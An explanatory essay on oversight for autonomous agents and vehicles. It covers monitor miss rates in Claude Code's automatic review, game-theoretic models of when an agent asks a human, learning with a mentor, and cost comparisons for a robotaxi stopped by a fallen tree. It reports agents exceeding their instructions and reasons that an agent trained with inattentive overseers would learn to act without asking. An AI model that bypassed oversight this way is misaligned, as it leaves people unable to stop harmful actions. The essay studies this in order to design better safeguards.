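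Anthropic measured the attention of 1,053 paid testers by including a clearly dangerous command in one request partway through each session. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with the idea that repeated requests reduce attention.

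The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may catch more of these commands. But they would have to catch several times as many as the testers did to reach even half.

### Automatic review

In Claude Code's automatic mode, another model checks risky actions in place of the user. In the same study, this model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked just under 90%. On this evidence, routine human approval adds very little to a good automatic check.

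After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is available. It therefore tries limiting the action first, then asking, then stopping. Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

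OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in Codex, where the main agent stays in its sandbox and a separate agent reviews its requests to go outside. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode. The figure indicates how much time users save, but not how many dangerous actions get through.

In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Asking an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes does not necessarily give it permission to overwrite their history. These mistakes were more about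 authority than competence, and a more capable agent could still exceed its authority in the same way.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, although it too comes from a company that wants its agent to run longer without interruption. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

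### The Oversight Game

An agent that can choose whether to ask may have an incentive not to. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice as a game between the agent and a human. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

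Overman and Bayati prove that, under two assumptions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The first assumption is that the game has a shared component *Φ*, such that

agent's value = *Φ* + *A*

human's value = *Φ* + *H*

where *A* depends only on how the human behaves and *H* only on how the agent behaves. (Mathematicians call this a Markov potential game.) The second assumption is that *H* does not fall when the agent stops asking, which means that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

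The proof relies on the human's behaviour, and therefore *A*, staying the same when the agent switches from asking to acting. If the agent gains 3, *Φ* must have risen by 3. If the human also saves time worth 1, *H* rises by 1 and the human gains 4. But if the human values being consulted and *H* falls by 5, the human loses 2 while the agent still gains 3, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The result is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. The hard part is specifying a reward that captures what the human wants. Overman and Bayati also cover rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most *κ* per step, the human's loss from the switch is at most

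4*κ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ*, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 40. In one of their own experiments, the penalty for a dangerous action is 50, so even a small disagreement could leave room for serious harm.

The model also gives the human no way to intervene when the agent chooses to act. Overman and Bayati omit this deliberately, to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily. But an agent that does not notice a danger will not ask, however good its incentives are, so the model describes only part of what a sandbox or an automatic reviewer has to do.

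In a test on 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, an agent trained with a shared reward asked in 99.4% of the risky situations and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human and oversaw 99.8% of the risky situations.

Real users are much less attentive, and this could change what the agent learns. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing 50 units of harm, an expected loss of 0.5, and asking the human causes a loss of 0.1. Asking is worthwhile if the human always catches the problem. But if the human catches it only 13.6% of the time, like Anthropic's testers, asking prevents an expected loss of about 0.07, which is less than the loss it causes. An agent trained with such a person would learn to act without asking.

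## How should a designer choose and combine the three responses?

A designer can compare the responses by estimating the average loss from each. The losses need a common unit, and money is the most practical, although any price for an injury is debatable. Leaving injuries unpriced doesn't avoid the problem, because a designer who lets a van drive past a possible power cable still accepts some risk of injury to deliver a parcel on time.

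### Expected losses

If the system carries out its proposed action without help, the expected loss is *pH*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *H* is the harm it then does. Chow's rule compares this with a single cost for handing the decision over. In practice, that cost depends on whether anybody answers:

escalation: *q*(*eH* + *cw*) + (1 − *q*)(*cD* + *L*)

- *q* is the chance that a reply arrives by the deadline, *D*.
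- *e* is the chance that the reply leads to a wrong decision.
- *c* is the cost of each second of waiting, and *w* is the average wait when a reply does arrive.
- *L* is the loss from the default on silence.

With probability *q*, the system gets an answer, and the loss comes from the wait and the operator's mistakes. Otherwise, the loss comes from waiting until the deadline and then using the default.

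The matching expressions for the other two responses are shorter:

limiting: *p′H′* + *k*

stopping: *M* + *cT*

Here *p′* is the chance that the limited action is still wrong, *H′* is the harm it then does, and *k* is the loss from doing the task more slowly or less well. *M* is the expected loss from the manoeuvre to the stopping place, and *T* is the time until somebody resolves the problem. The loss *c* includes danger as well as delay, so it can be low for a van stopped on a verge and high for the same van stopped in a traffic lane.

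The escalation formula simplifies one in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), which lets the quality of the answer and the loss from waiting change over time. For each moment before the deadline, the original formula takes the value of a reply, subtracts the loss from waiting so far, and multiplies the result by the chance of a reply at that moment. It then sums these products and adds the value of the system's own decision in the cases where nobody replies.

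### Why escalation needs a default

Without a deadline and a default, the second half of the escalation formula has no defined value, because the system keeps waiting and its loss grows by *c* every second until the operator responds.

Scerri and colleagues encountered this problem with software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, had to tell the other assistants whether its user would attend a meeting on time, and it could ask the user. In an early version, Friday would wait indefinitely for an answer. When none came, the other researchers wasted time waiting in the meeting room.

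The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. When the time ran out, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. The limit ended the waiting, but *L* was now large because Friday often could not make the decision well. A deadline helps only if the default does little harm when it is wrong.

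### The fallen tree in pounds

Return to the delivery van that has stopped short of a fallen tree, with leaves hiding the far end of the trunk. All the following figures are invented:

- Driving past at 30 km/h goes wrong 5% of the time, because the gap is too narrow or hides a cable. The average harm is then £10,000, so the expected loss is £500.
- Passing at walking pace, a metre from the branches, halves that chance and cuts the average harm to £1,000. The expected loss is £25, plus £5 for the delay.
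- The operator has extra information, such as a report from the road authority, and wrongly approves only one dangerous gap in 50. Since 5% of gaps are dangerous, *e* is 0.1% and *eH* is £10.
- If nobody answers, the van stays where it is and calls a road crew, which takes an hour to clear the tree. If the van stops without asking, it has the same wait. The stopping manoeuvre itself adds almost nothing.
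- Waiting on the verge costs 2p a second, or £72 an hour. Waiting in a live lane costs 50p a second, or £1,800 an hour, because the van holds up traffic and another vehicle may hit it.

When replies are quick, 98% arrive within a one-minute deadline, after 10 seconds on average. When they are slow, 60% arrive within a ten-minute deadline, after 5 minutes on average. On the verge with quick replies, the expected loss from escalation is

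0.98 × (10 + 0.02 × 10) + 0.02 × (0.02 × 60 + 72) ≈ £11

The other cases work the same way:

| | Drive on | Limit | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verge, quick replies | £500 | £30 | **£11** | £72 |
| Verge, slow replies | £500 | **£30** | £43 | £72 |
| Live lane, quick replies | £500 | **£30** | £51 | £1,800 |
| Live lane, slow replies | £500 | **£30** | £936 | £1,800 |

On the verge, asking an operator is best while replies take seconds, and moving at walking pace is best once they take minutes. Unanswered requests account for about £34 of the £43, so the company would gain more from answering every request than from answering some of them faster.

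In the live lane, driving at walking pace is the best choice even when the operator replies quickly. Stopping is now the worst choice. Asking the operator is also worse than driving on at 30 km/h when replies are slow.

The formula leaves out the cost of the van waiting for the crew when the operator rightly refuses. Including this cost would add £2 to £86 to the figures for asking but would not change the order in any row.

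If operators approve more than about one dangerous gap in 17, walking pace is better than asking them, even on the verge with quick replies. Operators looking at the same leaves through the same cameras could easily make mistakes that often.

The figures also assume that the van's problem is a lack of competence. If it instead needs permission to cross a solid centre line, it can only ask or stop. With the same figures, asking is then better than stopping in every row.

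The default, meaning what the van does if no reply comes, also matters a lot. Suppose the van then passes at walking pace instead of waiting for the crew, so *L* is £30. With slow replies on the verge, the loss from asking falls from £43 to £26, which is better than passing at walking pace straight away. With quick replies in the lane, it falls from £51 to £16. Asking first, then limiting the action if no reply comes, is therefore often better than either response alone. But the van can use this default only if it already has the authority to pass, because silence does not count as permission.

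### Learning from the answers

A system that learns from its operators' answers should need to ask them less often over time. Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error. They assume that good results later can make up for early mistakes, which is false when a mistake can kill someone.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) begin *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* by proving that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause an irreparable error, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the learner find it in another. The learner can ask about only a few groups, so it has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous, but the risks accumulate. If each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster,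 the chance of making 500 of them without a disaster is below 1%.

Under extra conditions, they prove the opposite. Over a long enough period, the learner avoids disaster almost as well as its mentor, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to performance on the whole task, in a world where the learner never gets to start again. In plain words, the main conditions are:

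- An action that the mentor approved in one situation is probably also safe in a very similar one.
- The mentor follows a consistent policy, and the policy is simple enough to learn from examples.
- The learner can measure exactly how similar its situation is to those it has already asked about.
- A mentor is always available, answers before the learner has to act, and is almost always safe.

The learner predicts what its mentor would do. If it has never seen the mentor choose that action in a similar situation, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random so that it can correct its predictions.

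These conditions are hard to meet. The proof assumes a mentor whose *q* is 1 and *w* is zero in the escalation formula, so it doesn't cover a van whose operators answer 60% of requests. Measuring similarity exactly amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The number of requests may also fall very slowly. In the 2025 proof, the limit on requests over *T* decisions grows roughly as

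*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million decisions would need about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. The researchers say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. For a designer, the useful lesson is that a falling number of requests is reassuring only if the system is good at noticing what it hasn't seen before.

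Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a system that has no mentor but can decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of zero, while acting brings at most a modest gain and may cause an unlimited loss. They prove that caution is necessary, because a learner that always acts at the first opportunity, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the only safe policy is never to act, so the learner never finds out which actions would have been fine.

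Between these extremes, the cautious algorithm does well over time, provided that doing nothing is harmless. That is roughly true for a van on a wide verge but not for one in a live lane, and an aircraft in flight does not have the option.

### When to take control back, and when to return it

Escalation may also hand over a whole task for a while, instead of a single decision. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that passes back and forth between an AI agent and a person who works with AI assistance. Their starting point is that errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and then misread the outcome of that edit too. They therefore let each error raise the rate of further errors for a time:

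error rate = base rate + fading effects of earlier errors

This is called a Hawkes process. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.4 to the rate, an increase that then halves every hour. Just after an isolated error, the rate is 0.5 an hour. Three hours later it has fallen to 0.15, and supervision is much less useful.

Yan and colleagues used two sets of records to test whether errors cluster. One contains 163 sessions of a coding agent on GitHub, with 161 decisions that included an error. On 78 sessions held back for testing, a model with memory of earlier errors predicted the timing and type of errors better than a matched model without memory. The other set contains 950 runs of the ODCV-Bench benchmark, with 270 failures, and memory improved predictions there too.

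The evidence is fairly thin, and Yan and colleagues call it exploratory. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, the error labels are provisional, and the advantage on an earlier, smaller test set could have been due to chance.

They studied the control decision itself only in simulation. A learned policy decided how urgently to switch between the agent and the person, and how much checking the person should do. It scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the agent started in charge, the person's share of the time depended heavily on the assumptions:

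| Change to the simulation | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Errors cluster half as strongly as in the standard case | 0.9% |
| Standard case | 46% |
| Errors cluster 1.5 times as strongly | 74% |
| Person's fixed cost 25% lower | 76% |
| Person's fixed cost 25% higher | 14% |

Switching from the cheaper person to the more expensive one also raised the average number of errors per run from 5.1 to 6.2. A company with expensive operators will therefore want to hand control back sooner, which under this model leads to more errors.

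The model assumes that the supervisor notices every error at once and that checking reduces later errors. It also controls only the rate of switching, so a takeover happens after a random delay. Even at the highest rate allowed, the average delay is 1/32 of the run, or 15 minutes in an eight-hour job. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include. The model is therefore better suited to deciding how long to supervise a coding agent after a morning of errors than to deciding when to stop a van.

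*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) suggests a useful asymmetry, in which a person can take control without the machine's agreement, but control returns to the machine only when both agree. *Flip-Team* (2026), which presents a related model, finds that in systems with linear motion and quadratic costs, the switching thresholds don't depend on the machine's current state, such as its position or speed. Engineers could therefore calculate the thresholds in advance, at least for machines simple enough to fit that description.

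### Conditions that favour each response

| | Limit the action | Ask an operator | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Too little for a person to respond | Longer than a typical reply takes | Enough to reach the stopping place |
| Likely problem | A misjudged distance, speed or amount | Missing permission, or a fact that a person can find out | Sensors or controls that the system can no longer rely on |
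| What it needs | A limit that software can measure and enforce | An operator who is available and makes few mistakes | A place where waiting costs little |
| When it fails | The smaller action is still unlawful or irreversible | The operator has the same poor information as the system | The stopped system becomes a hazard |
| Example | A van slows down beside a possible obstacle | An AI agent asks before exceeding its budget | A robot arm halts after losing its camera |

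Several responses may apply at once. For example, a van that has a failing camera and needs permission to cross a solid line has reasons to slow down, stop and ask an operator.

### A combined design

A combined design for the van starts with limits that always apply to both the operator and the driving software, and a safety filter can enforce them. If the operator approves the gap, the van still passes at walking pace. This cuts the loss from the operator's mistakes from £10 to £1, but the slower passage costs £5. Tesla similarly caps its remote drivers' speed and, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, allows them direct control only after every other kind of intervention has failed.

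Before asking an operator, the van should take a holding action, which reduces the expected loss from waiting and leaves the decision open. For example, it can move out of the lane and onto the verge. When replies are slow, this cuts the expected loss of asking from £936 to £43, so it is worthwhile unless the move has an expected loss of more than about £890. Similarly, an AI agent can hold an email by saving it as a draft.

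The assistants at the University of Southern California could postpone a meeting, which inconvenienced the other participants but gave the user longer to reply. In an early version, one assistant followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. A holding action therefore needs a limit on how often the system may repeat it, and one long delay may be better than many short ones.

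The van then asks the operator, with a deadline that depends on where it is waiting. Passing at walking pace has an expected loss of £30 without an answer and £6 with the operator's approval, so an answer is worth at most £24. Waiting uses up that benefit in 48 seconds in the live lane and in 20 minutes on the verge. More precisely, the van should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next second is greater than *c*/24, where *c* is the cost of waiting in pounds per second. This threshold is 1 in 48 in the lane and 1 in 1,200 on the verge.

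The request should state the deadline and what the van will do if nobody replies. Otherwise, an operator who assumes the van will stay stopped until they reply may take too long to assess a dangerous gap. The van should also withdraw a question once it no longer needs the answer. This would happen often, since Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that Waymo's cars usually solve the problem before the assistant can reply.

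When the operator doesn't reply, the van passes at walking pace if the width of the gap is the only uncertainty. It stays on the verge if it needs permission. It should also stay if it detects a possible live cable, because waiting for the crew is better once the average harm from a mistake at walking pace exceeds about £2,700.

The conditions for resuming should be stricter than those for stopping, or the van may start and stop repeatedly. Before moving again, the van should recheck the scene, confirm that the operator's approval is recent, and make sure that whatever made it stop is gone.

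A whole fleet can return to service in stages. Baidu suspended its robotaxi service in Wuhan after a mass stoppage on 31 March 2026, and by August some users could book rides again. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a limited return to outlying districts, away from the busiest streets, and says Baidu had still not published what caused the failure or what it had changed. Starting with a small area limits the damage if the fault returns. But if the fault appears only when hundreds of cars share the same network, a month without trouble in the suburbs is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

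### Testing the parts

Each part needs its own test:

| Part | Test | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Send forbidden commands, both from the driving software and from an operator | The van carries one out |
| Holding action | Trigger it at many points on every permitted road, sometimes with a sensor switched off | The van has no acceptable place within reach |
| Question | Mix in pictures with known answers, at busy and quiet times | Operators approve dangerous gaps or reply late |
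| Default | Cut the connection before and after the van sends a question | The van waits past its deadline |
| Resuming | Change the scene after the operator approves, or deliver the approval late | The van acts on an outdated answer |

To show with 95% confidence that its operators approve fewer than one dangerous gap in 17, a company must test them on about 50 pictures of dangerous gaps, and they must reject every one. Dangerous gaps should be as rare in the test as in real work, because people miss rare targets more often. If 5% of the pictures show dangerous gaps, the test needs about 1,000 pictures.

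The results also give the designer real values for *q*, *w* and *e*. A company should measure these values separately for busy periods, when the queue for operators can grow quickly, rather than rely on an annual average.

### Parts that fail together

A design can fail even when every part passes its own test, because one event may affect several parts at once. The storm that brought down the tree may also slow the operators' replies, fill the verge with other stopped vehicles and delay the road crew.

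Averages hide this. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100 the van can wait on the verge and replies are quick, while on the remaining day it has to wait in the lane and replies are slow. If it meets one fallen tree a day and always asks, with the original default of waiting for the crew, its average loss is

0.99 × £11 + 0.01 × £936 ≈ £21

A designer who put the average reply time, answer rate and waiting cost into the formula would get only about £12. Nearly half of the true loss comes from one day in a hundred, and that share would be higher in practice because storms bring down more trees.

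The Wuhan stoppage shows how badly such failures can combine. Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of passengers stuck in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

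A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. No investigation has been published, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, one fault stopped the cars in dangerous places and probably also prevented remote staff from moving them. Stopping on the spot may have looked like a reasonable default for a single car on a quiet street with help nearby.

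The same commentary describes a draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a vehicle to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. To meet that requirement, the default has to work using only the equipment on board.

A designer can look for shared weaknesses by listing the components that the limits, the holding action and the default each need. If all three rely on one laser scanner, its failure disables them all, and the van needs another way to measure distance. The company should then switch off shared components in a realistic trial, which should include cutting the connection to the whole fleet at once.
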